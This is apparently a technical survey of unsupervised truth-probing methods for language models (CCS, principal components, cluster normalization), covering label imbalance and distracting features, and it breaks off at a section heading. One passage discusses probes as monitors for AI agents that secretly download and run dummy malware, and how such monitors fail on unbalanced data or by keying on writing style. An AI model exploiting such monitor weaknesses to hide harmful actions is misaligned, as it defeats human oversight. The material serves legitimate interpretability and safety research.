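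Without the choice of sign, random probes would average exactly 50%, because every direction is as likely as its opposite. But choosing the sign can't explain the 75% by itself, since it would raise random guessing on 400 questions to only about 52%.

In a reply to the post, Burns agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50%, and took their success as further evidence that accurate directions can be salient. Burns thought this success was not too surprising for UnifiedQA, because training on question answering should make truth especially prominent in that model. Burns also recalled a test in one other setting where random probes had performed close to chance.

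Farquhar and colleagues adopted random probes as a minimum baseline for their comparisons. Mallen and Belrose drew ten million random probes and applied them to the last token of the prompt, without contrast pairs. They chose each probe's sign using Alice's easy questions and tested the probe on Bob's hard ones. They report that specifying a direction with an AUROC of at least 0.75 takes only "a few bits" of information, so such directions are not especially rare.

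### Scaling

Burns and colleagues divide all the numbers in an activation by a single factor, which they compute separately for the Yes texts and the No texts. If the two factors are equal, every contrast difference scales by the same proportion and the top component stays the same. If they differ, features that the two texts share no longer cancel completely. For example, if a shared feature contributes 10 to both texts and the factors are 1 and 1.1, then 10 − 9.09 = 0.91 remains in the contrast difference. The factors are probably close, since the texts are nearly identical.

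Farquhar and colleagues instead divide each number in the activation by its own standard deviation, which can change the top component considerably. Suppose the first number shifts by ±2 with truth but also varies with the question's topic, with a standard deviation of 6. The second number shifts by ±1 with some irrelevant difference between the two texts and with nothing else. The topic cancels in the contrast differences, which are ±4 for the first number and ±2 for the second, so without the division the top component is truth.

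The standard deviations, however, are computed from the activations before the topic cancels. They are $\sqrt{2^2+6^2} \approx 6.3$ for the first number and 1 for the second. After division, the contrast differences are ±0.63 and ±2, so the top component is the irrelevant feature. If the two features were swapped, the same division would make truth the top component. Real features are spread across many numbers, so the top component would more often rotate partway toward another feature than switch to it completely.

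Burns and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem. Variance is not an intrinsic property of a network, because one could stretch a direction in activation space and adjust the later layers to compensate, without any change in the network's behaviour. Their remedy is the clustering method already mentioned, bimodal salience search. It looks for a direction along which the contrast differences form two tight groups, by minimizing

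$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\{\theta^\top d \mid \theta^\top d < 0\} + \operatorname{Var}\{\theta^\top d \mid \theta^\top d \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{Var}\{\theta^\top d\}}.$$

Adjusting a number's weight can offset a change in its scale, so the best achievable value does not depend on scaling. On average, the method was hardly more accurate than the top-component method, but on T0 it reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3%.

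For CCS, too, a change in weights can offset any rescaling, so the same probes are available in principle. Scaling still affects training, which Burns and colleagues start from a weight vector of length one and run for 1,000 steps. If the activations in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the truth probe would need a weight of 300 instead of 3 to produce the same probabilities. Training might not reach that weight in 1,000 steps, and any penalty on large weights would make it harder to reach.

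### Normalizing new questions

Normalizing a new question requires texts from other questions. If the question were normalized alone, its Yes text would be its own average, so subtraction would leave a vector of zeros, and the same would happen to its No text. Laurito and colleagues hold out 30% of the questions for testing and, following Burns and colleagues, normalize them with averages computed from that test set. This adapts to new wording, but it makes each prediction depend on which other questions are in the test set.

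The alternative is to reuse the averages from training, which works for single questions but assumes that the appended answer has the same effect as before. If a new prompt template shifted the first number in the worked example by 5 instead of 3, subtracting the old averages would leave 2 for every Yes text and −2 for every No text. Any probe with some weight on that number would be biased towards the same answer for every question.

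## When most of the answers are the same

Mean normalization assumes that Yes and No are correct about equally often. If Yes is usually correct, most texts that end in Yes are true, and their average activation reflects both truth and the word "Yes". Subtracting the average then removes part of the feature the probe should find. The 2022 experiments could not reveal this problem because Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset, but real questions are often lopsided. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* gives the example of asking whether an AI's plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer is hopefully almost always No.

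### How much of truth the subtraction removes

Let $p$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes. Suppose the appended answer contributes a vector $w$ to every Yes text and $-w$ to every No text, while truth contributes $t$ to true texts and $-t$ to false ones. A Yes text then has the activation $w + t$ if Yes is correct and $w - t$ if it is not, so the averages are

$$\mu^+ = w + pt - (1-p)t = w + (2p-1)t, \qquad \mu^- = -w - (2p-1)t.$$

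Subtracting them removes $w$, as intended, but also shifts every activation along $t$ unless $p = \tfrac12$. The contrast differences become

$$d = \begin{cases} 4(1-p)\,t & \text{if Yes is correct} \\ -4p\,t & \text{if No is correct.}\end{cases}$$

Their average is zero, and their variance along the direction of $t$ is

$$p\cdot 16(1-p)^2\|t\|^2 + (1-p)\cdot 16p^2\|t\|^2 = 16\,p(1-p)\,\|t\|^2.$$

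In a balanced set, the two answers lie at $2t$ and $-2t$. As $p$ rises, the Yes answers move towards zero and the No answers move away from it. Zero is the threshold for both unsupervised methods. CCS has an adjustable constant $b$, but changing $b$ does not move the threshold, because the averaged prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+) > p(x^-)$, which depends only on the sign of $\theta^\top d$.

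The table shows the consequences when $t$ has length 1, the contrast differences also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe has found the direction of $t$.

| Share of Yes answers | Position of Yes answers | Position of No answers | Variance due to truth, relative to balance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 100% | 98% |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 64% | 83% |
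| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 36% | 69% |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 4% | 52% |

Almost all of the probe's errors are on questions with the common answer, because even a little noise pushes them across the threshold. When 90% of the answers are Yes, the probe does worse than answering Yes to every question.

However, subtraction moves all contrast differences by the same amount, so it does not change their order along any direction. The AUROC depends only on that order, and in this example it is 0.998 in every row. If a probe's AUROC falls when the training set becomes unbalanced, the direction learned in training must be worse.

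The shrinking variance makes that likely. Suppose the next most salient feature has a share $r$ of the variance that truth has in a balanced set, and that imbalance does not affect this feature. Truth remains the top component only while $4p(1-p) > r$, or

$$p < \tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{1-r}\big)$$

when Yes is the more common answer. If the competing feature has half as much variance as truth, it takes over at about 85% Yes answers. If it has a tenth as much, it takes over at about 97%. CCS has no such exact limit, but it also favours directions with high variance.

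If every answer is Yes, all contrast differences contain the same $2t$, and subtraction removes it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues point out in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* that training with a convex loss, such as logistic loss, could not do better than chance here even with labels. After subtraction, any linear probe gives true and false texts the same average score, and under a convex loss, giving every text that average is at least as good as giving scores that vary around it.

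In practice, a language model may represent truth more strongly for some statements than for others. These differences remain after the subtraction, so an unsupervised method could still find the truth direction in a completely unbalanced set. But with the threshold at zero, the probe would separate strongly represented true statements from weakly represented ones.

### Film reviews and textual entailment

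Tom Angsten and Ami Hays, who wrote the 2023 study of label imbalance, noticed the assumption while trying to replicate the 2022 results. They illustrate it with a drawing of a few contrast pairs in which Yes is correct for a third of the questions. After subtraction, the false text in one pair lies further in the direction of truth than the true text, so accuracy is 67% even if CCS finds exactly the right direction.

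They then tested CCS on some of the models and datasets from the 2022 paper, removing questions with one of the two answers until they reached the imbalance they wanted. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell, and the drop was considerable from an 80–20 split onward. On the textual entailment dataset RTE, the drop was milder and became considerable at 90–10. In the calculation above, truth retains 64% of its variance at 80–20 and 36% at 90–10.

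The fall in AUROC on film reviews suggests that CCS found worse directions, in addition to any problem with the threshold. Angsten and Hays also found that CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets, which would make sense if truth was initially much more prominent than other features there. Their published plots show only CCS, but they argue that the conclusion extends to other methods based on contrast pairs. This is reasonable because the top-component method loses the same variance.

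Imbalance does not explain every poor result, such as the low accuracy of CCS on GPT-J with the balanced datasets of 2022.

### Mathematics and shell commands

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026) includes a broader test, covering three conditions that standard benchmarks lack: features more salient than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions without a definite answer. Each method receives a language model without chat training, unlabelled examples of a hard task and, in some cases, labelled examples of a much easier one. Only the supervised methods that serve as upper bounds may use knowledge of how often each answer is correct.

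The unsupervised methods include CCS, the top-component method and a form of prompting in which the model's own earlier answers serve as worked examples. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on simple labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the hard task. All the probes read the layer where CCS worked best on an unmodified set of mathematics problems.

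One experiment used contrast pairs about whether a proposed solution to a GSM8K mathematics problem was correct. The share of correct solutions in the training set ranged from 0% to 100%, and the probes were tested on ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. CCS and the top-component method did much worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set, as expected, but did as well or better when trained on only incorrect ones.

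The derivation above predicts equal harm in both cases, because $p(1-p)$ is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps $p$ should be the share of solutions that the model represents as correct, rather than the share that are correct. Suppose the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, represented 95% of the correct solutions and half of the incorrect ones as correct. The variance of truth, as the model represents it, would then be 100% of its maximum in a training set of only incorrect solutions, 80% in the balanced set, and 19% in the set of only correct solutions. This would reproduce the pattern, but nobody has measured those shares.

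The other experiment is closer to a real use. Each example is a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent ran on a computer during an assigned task. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. The prompt asks whether the sequence is suspicious, and the appended answers are Yes and No. Canavan and colleagues obtained 3,438 sequences, about two thirds of them safe, from earlier work on controlling AI agents. They used different tasks for training and testing. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

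When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although its training data contained no commands. Imbalance could not affect it because it did not use the unbalanced set. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 after balanced training.

It is hard to tell how much of the weakness comes from imbalance. Canavan and colleagues report that the unsupervised methods already performed poorly with balanced training, which they attribute partly to salient features such as text length, and that imbalance often made the results worse. Even the balanced results may overstate how well the methods work, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could partly separate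 the two groups by writing style. AUROC also ignores the threshold, so a monitor that has to answer Yes or No could do considerably worse than these figures suggest.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They trained a probe on both the CCS loss for the hard task and a supervised loss for the easy task, and they combined 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, weighted by their agreement with one another or by their success on the easy task. None of these combinations exceeded 0.75 on the two unbalanced sets of commands either.

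### Does balancing a dataset require labels?

For most datasets, Burns and colleagues selected 500 questions with each answer, which requires knowing the answers. The probe never receives these labels, but it benefits from them, because balancing the answers keeps information about truth out of the averages that normalization subtracts. This is acceptable in an experiment, but the resulting accuracy applies only to new sets that are also balanced.

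The comparison with the model's own answers depends on balance too. On a set with 90% Yes answers, calibrating the model to choose each option half the time would limit its accuracy to 60%, since at least 40% of its predictions would be No where the correct answer is Yes.

Imbalance is much less of a problem for probes trained with labels. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested supervised probes for spam and dishonesty that were trained on only one to ten examples of the rare class. On average, adding many examples of the common class worked better than training on equal numbers of both.

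A researcher who knew the overall share of Yes answers, but no individual labels, could move the threshold until the probe answered Yes to that share of the questions. They could also use the share to work out which of the probe's two groups contains the Yes answers. In an unbalanced set, the common answers cluster near zero and the rare ones form a long tail on the other side, so if most answers are Yes, the tail contains the No answers. Neither step would help if the probe had found the wrong direction.

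Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers, to label the training set roughly, and then resampling the set to balance the rough labels. They did not test this, and it would help little when one answer is very rare. If 10 of 1,000 command sequences are malicious and the classifier is right on 80% of each kind, it flags 8 malicious sequences and 198 safe ones. Drawing half of the new training set from the flagged sequences and half from the others raises the malicious share from 1% to only about 2%. If the malicious share started at 10%, the same procedure would raise it to about 17%. The new set would also contain many safe sequences that the classifier flagged, and whatever made them look suspicious might itself become a salient feature.

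### Randomizing the order of the options

Another approach is to put the answer options in random order, as in the topic templates from 2022, so that "choice 1" and "choice 2" are each correct about half the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of that share is 1.6 percentage points. Even at 55%, truth would keep 99% of the variance it has at an even split.

Choosing the answer options may require labels, even though shuffling them does not. The options in the 2022 paper always included the correct topic. Two topics drawn at random would include it for only half of the AG News articles, which have four possible topics, and for one in seven DBpedia entries, which have fourteen.

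The correct answer to a yes-no question is always one of the two options, so one could write "Choice 1: No. Choice 2: Yes." and shuffle the order of the answers. This balances the labels, but a text that ends in "choice 2" now asserts Yes for some questions and No for others. If asserting Yes contributes $v$ to the activation and asserting No contributes $-v$, subtracting the averages for "choice 1" and "choice 2" no longer removes this effect. The contrast differences contain $\pm 2t$ for truth and $\pm 2v$ for the assertion. When 90% of the correct answers are Yes, the true text also asserts Yes in 90% of the pairs.

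The top component then lies between $t$ and $v$. If the two are orthogonal and $t$ is longer, the probe classifies the rare No questions correctly. If $v$ is longer, the probe answers Yes to every question, which makes it 90% accurate but wrong on every No question. Computing separate averages for the two orders would remove $v$, but within each order the same choice is correct 90% of the time, so subtracting those averages would again remove part of the truth signal.

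Randomizing the order therefore works best when the options mean something different in every question, as in COPA. It also suits the task of choosing the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, although without labels nobody can guarantee that exactly one solution is correct.

Detecting rare events is particularly difficult to recast in this way. If 1% of command sequences are malicious and a researcher pairs them at random, only about 2% of the pairs contain exactly one malicious sequence. In nearly all the others, neither sequence is malicious, so the question of which one is malicious has no correct answer. A probe's confidence may not drop on these pairs. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither true nor false, the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

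## Irrelevant words and stated opinions that the probe finds instead

An unsupervised probe can find something other than truth even when the answers are balanced, because the questions may differ in some other way that has a stronger effect on the activations. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding irrelevant material to ordinary prompts and checking what the probes detected.

The experiments used three of the 2022 datasets (IMDB film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia) and three models. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and predicts each token from the ones before it. The other two were T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. The experiments used activations at the last token, taken from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla and from the encoder output in the T5 models. They compared CCS, the top-component method and k-means, which sorts the contrast differences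 into two clusters. Each method was run with 50 random seeds, and every run was reported.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

The default prompt gives a film review and then the words "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" or "negative". For the modified prompt, Farquhar and colleagues added a full stop and one more word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair ended with the same word, such as "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana".

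They scored each probe against both the review's sentiment and the added word. Since they had assigned the words at random, a probe that sorts the reviews perfectly by word gets the sentiment right only half the time.

On Chinchilla, all three methods classified sentiment well with the default prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the modified one. The top-component method and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The 50 CCS runs differed only in their starting weights. Many of them matched the added word on 100% of the reviews, but others did not, and those evidently failed to classify sentiment too.

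The effect depended on the dataset and the model. Results on BoolQ were roughly the same as on the film reviews, although accuracy on BoolQ was not high even without the added word. On DBpedia, the correct choice remained the most prominent feature and the added word came second, so the top-component method and k-means still did well, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was generally less affected, but some CCS runs on it found the added word.

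This experiment adds an irrelevant word, which also changes the last token, the one the probe reads. That token is "positive" or "negative" in the default prompt but part of "Banana" or "Shed" in the modified one. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from reading a token where truth is less prominent. Adding "Banana" to every text would separate this effect from that of the varying word, but Farquhar and colleagues report no such control. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a smaller model, a supervised probe could still read the answer from the new token with 94% accuracy.

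### Alice's opinion

The second experiment does not change the last token. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A randomly chosen opinion follows the review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The prompt continues with "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is" and the appended answer.

On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. CCS was no longer split between two outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations along their top three principal components, the points separated mainly by Alice's opinion, with smaller subgroups by sentiment. They found a similar pattern for most combinations of model and dataset, and at every Chinchilla layer they tried.

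T5-FLAN-XXL was again the exception. One statement of Alice's view had too little effect on it, so Farquhar and colleagues used five, adding sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". When they varied the number of statements from zero to seven, one was enough to make the probes follow Alice on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. They suspect that instruction tuning made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust, which would fit Burns's suggestion that training on question answering makes truth especially prominent.

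The random assignment made the failure easy to see. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews, a probe that tracked her opinions would be 90% accurate, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a good truth probe.

### Why the added word does not cancel

These results are puzzling at first because both texts in a pair contain the added word. A probe that only detected the word would have a high consistency loss, and taking the difference between the two texts' activations should cancel the word's effect.

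But the word can change the effect of the appended answer, as the topic did in the earlier example with questions about films. Let $s$ be 1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let $w$ be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let $y$ be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The text is true when $s$ and $y$ match, so the product $sy$ is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Leaving out everything else in the text, the activation is

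$$\phi = s\,a + w\,b + sy\,t + sw\,m.$$

The vectors $a$, $b$ and $t$ represent the appended answer, the added word and truth. The last vector, $m$, represents an interaction between the answer and the word. Its coefficient $sw$ is 1 for texts that end in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

If both kinds of review and both added words are equally common and independent of each other, the average activation is $a$ for the "positive" texts and $-a$ for the "negative" texts. Mean normalization therefore leaves

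$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = w\,b + y\,t + w\,m, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = w\,b - y\,t - w\,m,$$

and the contrast difference is

$$d = 2y\,t + 2w\,m.$$

The word's own vector $b$ has cancelled, but the interaction term $2w\,m$ remains. Laurito and colleagues derived this remainder for two groups of questions.

Truth and the distraction now have the same form, a question-level sign multiplied by a vector. Suppose $t = (1, 0)$ and $m = (0, 2)$.

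| Review | Added word | Contrast difference |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | (2, 4) |
| Favourable | Shed | (2, −4) |
| Unfavourable | Banana | (−2, 4) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (−2, −4) |

The first number has variance 4 and the second has variance 16, so the top component is the second number, which sorts the reviews by the added word. If the lengths of $t$ and $m$ were swapped, the same method would sort every review correctly by sentiment. When the two vectors are not orthogonal, the top component mixes both, but each prediction still follows whichever vector contributes more to the score, and only noise produces intermediate accuracies.

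CCS also tends to find directions of high variance, because its confidence loss tends to be lower along them. A probe with a weight of 1 on the second number has a loss of 0.014, compared with 0.072 for the same weight on the first. Choosing the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, could therefore select a probe that tracks the distraction.

The random seed may also matter because several directions have low loss. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose pairs fail to isolate a single contrasting feature. Laurito and colleagues' fuller derivation also allows the model to represent truth differently depending on the added word, which adds a term with the coefficient $syw$ in the notation above. A probe that detected this term would sort the reviews by whether $y$ and $w$ match, and would score 50% on both sentiment and the added word. This could explain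 some of the runs that found neither, although nobody has checked.

The even split between "Banana" and "Shed" also maximizes the variance due to the interaction. By the same calculation as for unbalanced answers, if 90% of the reviews had "Banana", this variance would be 36% of what it is at an even split. In the example, it would fall from 16 to 5.8, still above truth's 4. An interaction only 1.5 times as long as $t$ would have more variance than truth at an even split but less at 90%.

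The probe in this example illustrates the first section's theorem about arbitrary yes-or-no properties. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe can be transformed into one that has the same symmetric CCS loss but sorts the questions by any chosen property. A linear probe can sort them this way only if the activations contain a direction like $m$.

### Do language models represent such combinations?

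A model has no obvious reason to compute whether "positive" goes with "Banana". In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) describes doubting that the experimental results were possible. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, had replied that models represent the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. When coded as 1 or −1, the XOR is the product $sw$ with its sign reversed, so a linear probe that can read one can read the other.

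Marks tried to prove Shah wrong by testing LLaMA-2-13B on statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", half of them with "not" and half without. Marks put "Alice:" in front of a random half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained supervised linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. A probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no apparent use for this information.

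Marks then subtracted separate averages from the statements with and without "not", which is equivalent to mean normalization. Linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its combination with "Alice". This follows from the derivation, since subtracting the averages removes the average effect of "not" but leaves its interaction with "Alice".

The interaction was much less salient than the features it combined. In Marks's principal component analysis, "not" appeared along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their combination became visible only from the sixth onward. This is compatible with the interaction's dominance in the Banana experiment, because normalization and subtraction remove $a$ and $b$ from the contrast differences, so the interaction only has to be more salient than truth.

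The evidence for such combinations is mixed. One reader who tried a similar test on another model, with Amazon reviews and the names Alice and Bob, could detect each feature with over 90% accuracy but the combination with at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any separate representation of the combination, because if all four cases are equally common, detecting whether at least one feature is present gives the right answer in three of them.

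Marks repeated the tests on a copy of LLaMA with shuffled weights and concluded that the combinations do not arise just by chance in a large space. Shah's explanation is that they are useful, because a model that stores two features and their XOR can compute any logical function of the two linearly. Another reader suggested that the model may never compute the XOR itself. If it represents one feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for example because the same components process both, a linear probe can detect the difference. Whatever the origin of $m$, its effect on an unsupervised probe depends only on its length relative to $t$.

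### Truth as a match between words

For film reviews, truth and distraction are not sharply distinct, because truth is itself a match between the review and the appended answer. Removing every interaction between the answer and the rest of the text would therefore also remove truth.

The match need not involve judging whether a statement is correct. Marks suggests that combinations such as "great" in the review and "positive" at the end are useful clues. A probe that added up many such clues could be quite accurate even in a small model that represents individual words but not truth in general. Marks had long been puzzled that the 2022 experiments worked at all, and offers this as a possible reason.

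Alice's opinion has the same ambiguity, because one text in each pair repeats the word she used and the other does not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their probe may simply detect whether the two words are the same. Their other datasets do not resolve the ambiguity, because Alice's view and the appended answer again share their wording, such as "true" or "choice 1". The effect of repeating her opinion does not resolve it either, since each repetition also adds another copy of the word. A better test would have her call the film a masterpiece or a waste of time, without using either answer word.

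The probe could also be detecting which answer the model predicts will come next, which would not require any representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt includes a statement that everyone copies Alice's answers, followed by a request for an answer, so repeating her answer is a likely continuation for a model trained to continue text.

In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used prompts with worked examples of Alice's answers instead of a stated opinion on the question itself. Alice identifies the topic of encyclopedia entries correctly, except that she gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs then predicted her wrong answers for new companies while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. Word repetition alone cannot easily explain this. The top-component method and k-means mostly kept giving the correct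 answers, so this distraction was weaker than the explicit opinion.

### Replications on smaller models

Laurito and colleagues repeated all three experiments on smaller, more recent models. In the first experiment, they drew the added words from a general English word list so that the result would not depend on "Banana" and "Shed". Their main model was Mistral-7B, which they probed at layer 24.

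| Modified film-review prompt | CCS | Top-component method | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 51% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 68% | 85% |

These accuracies are for sentiment. The random words reproduced the earlier failure almost completely. Laurito and colleagues found similar results for Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. Their proposed remedy, cluster normalization, raised the accuracy of both methods on Mistral's random-word prompts.

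Alice's opinion had a weaker effect. Most CCS probes on Mistral were near chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion. Low accuracy on the correct answers is therefore not enough to show that a probe has found a particular distraction, so a researcher also has to score the probe against that distraction. On the other models, Alice's opinion often did distract the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

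Adding Alice's opinion also changed the models' own answers little in most cases. Phi-3 classified 93% of the reviews correctly without it and 92% with it. It would have scored about 50% by copying her random opinions. So the idea that the prompt makes her answer the likely continuation fits some models poorly.

Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the result of the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies. On Mistral, most CCS probes remained accurate on companies and none reproduced her wrong answers, while the top-component method classified every company example correctly. The prompt misled the model's own answers much more, lowering their accuracy on companies from 96% to 39%. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Mistral, with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, does not represent her implied opinion clearly enough to distract a probe. Nobody has tested this by comparing models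 of different sizes from the same family.

### Distractions in mathematics, politics and online comments

Real datasets rarely have "Banana" at the end of half their questions, so Canavan and colleagues tried more natural distractions on Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of experiments, each prompt contained a GSM8K mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The appended answers were "True" and "False".

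They then picked one of the two solutions at random and either added that a professor had given the same numerical answer, filled the solution with extra punctuation, or rewrote it in the past or future tense. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense.

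The professor's opinion is in one respect a cleaner test than Alice's, because a probe cannot follow it by checking whether the opinion and the appended answer are the same word. The professor gives a number, while the appended answer is "True" or "False". The model has to connect the number to one of the solutions, and that solution to the claim. It could still do this by matching numbers, without representing what the professor believes.

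In other experiments, Canavan and colleagues used features already present in the data instead of inserting them. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and its labels for factual correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels. Almost every method's predictions still did when the question was whether the statement was factually correct.

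Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' predictions still matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Canavan and colleagues found different exceptions in the two datasets. Combining many principal components avoided the political distraction but not toxicity, while prompting the model with its own earlier answers worked better on the comments.

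Both texts of a pair contain the same political statement, so the statement's leaning can affect the contrast differences only by changing the effect of "True" and "False", as "Banana" did with "positive" and "negative". But the problem extends beyond contrast pairs, since ordinary prompting and the probe trained with labels on easy number comparisons also failed on the political statements.

Canavan and colleagues attribute these results to salience, but they infer which feature is more salient largely from which one the methods found. An independent check would use the labels to measure how much of the variance of the contrast differences each feature accounts for, then test whether the probe finds the feature with the larger share. Explaining why the probe misses truth would also help. A model with 8 billion parameters may easily classify a statement as left-wing but have too little information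 to judge whether a politician's figures are correct. In that case $t$ would be short, and a supervised probe would do poorly too.

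## Normalizing within groups of similar questions

If a researcher knew which film reviews came with "Banana" and which with "Shed", they could remove the distraction by normalizing the two groups separately, as Burns and colleagues did with each prompt template. In real data, nobody has a list of the distractions, so Laurito and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to find groups of similar contrast pairs, and subtract separate averages in each group. They call this cluster normalization. It changes only the activations, so it can be combined with CCS, the top-component method or any other unsupervised probe.

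### The procedure

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair: $\bar\phi_i = \tfrac12\big(\phi(x_i^+) + \phi(x_i^-)\big)$.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters according to these pair averages.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the texts with each appended answer separately.
4. Train a single probe on the pairs from all clusters together.
5. Test the probe on new pairs with ordinary normalization, which uses one average per appended answer.

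For the second step, Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of points separated by sparser ones, without requiring the number of clusters in advance. They set the minimum cluster size to five pairs. HDBSCAN can leave isolated points outside every cluster, so a user has to decide whether to discard those pairs or normalize them as a separate group.

For the third step, let $\mu_c^+$ be the average activation of the texts in cluster $c$ that end in "positive", and let $\sigma_c^+$ be their standard deviation. Each of these texts then becomes

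$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+) - \mu_c^+}{\sigma_c^+}.$$

Texts that end in "negative" have their own average and standard deviation.

Laurito and colleagues do not use the clusters in testing, because a new contrast pair may come from a different dataset and fit none of them. They want the probe to read a direction in the unaltered activation space.

### Why the pair average hides the answer

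The previous section wrote an activation as a sum of vectors for the appended answer, the added word, truth and an interaction. One more term is needed here, for the sentiment of the review itself, which the model may represent whichever answer follows:

$$\phi = s\,a + w\,b + y\,r + sy\,t + sw\,m.$$

As before, $s$ is the appended answer, $w$ the added word and $y$ the review's sentiment, each coded as 1 or −1. The new vector $r$ represents the sentiment. The two texts of a pair have the same $w$ and $y$ but opposite $s$, so every term that contains $s$ cancels in the average:

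$$\bar\phi = w\,b + y\,r.$$

Averaging the two activations in a pair cancels the appended answer, and it also cancels truth, since one text is true and the other false. The question-level features remain. The contrast difference instead cancels $b$ and $r$ and keeps $t$ and $m$. Clustering the pair averages therefore uses the part of the activations that ordinary probing discards.

If $b$ is much longer than $r$, the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, $w$ is always 1, so the interaction $sw\,m$ has the same value in every text that ends in "positive. Banana", and subtracting the cluster average removes it completely. If half of the cluster's reviews are favourable, truth averages to zero, so the subtraction leaves it intact.

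If $r$ is much longer than $b$, the clusters separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In the favourable cluster, every text with "positive" is true, so the cluster average contains all of $t$, and subtracting it removes truth. The interaction remains because both words occur in the cluster. The table shows both cases for the earlier example with $t = (1, 0)$ and $m = (0, 2)$, without dividing by the standard deviation.

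| Review | Added word | Contrast difference, ordinary normalization | Clusters follow the word | Clusters follow the sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | (2, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Favourable | Shed | (2, −4) | (2, 0) | (0, −4) |
| Unfavourable | Banana | (−2, 4) | (−2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (−2, −4) | (−2, 0) | (0, −4) |

Normalizing within clusters can therefore help a probe detect truth or prevent it from doing so. With a weaker interaction, such as $m = (0, 0.5)$, the probe would have detected truth after ordinary normalization, but normalizing within clusters that follow the sentiment would make it detect the added word instead.

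When clusters partly overlap with truth, normalizing within them removes part of the truth signal. The calculation for unbalanced datasets applies within each cluster, so a 90–10 split reduces the variance due to truth to 36% of what it would be in a balanced cluster. Testing uses ordinary normalization, so this affects only the direction the probe learns. The threshold is unaffected as long as the test set is balanced.

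However, the interaction is still present in the test pairs, so the probe works only if its direction is nearly orthogonal to $m$. In the table, the probe learns the direction (1, 0) when the clusters follow the word, and the interaction has no effect on its score. If $m$ were (1.2, 1.6), which has the same length, the probe would learn the same direction, but its score on a test pair would be $2y + 2.4w$. It would again sort the reviews by the added word, despite perfect clustering.

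### Results on Mistral-7B

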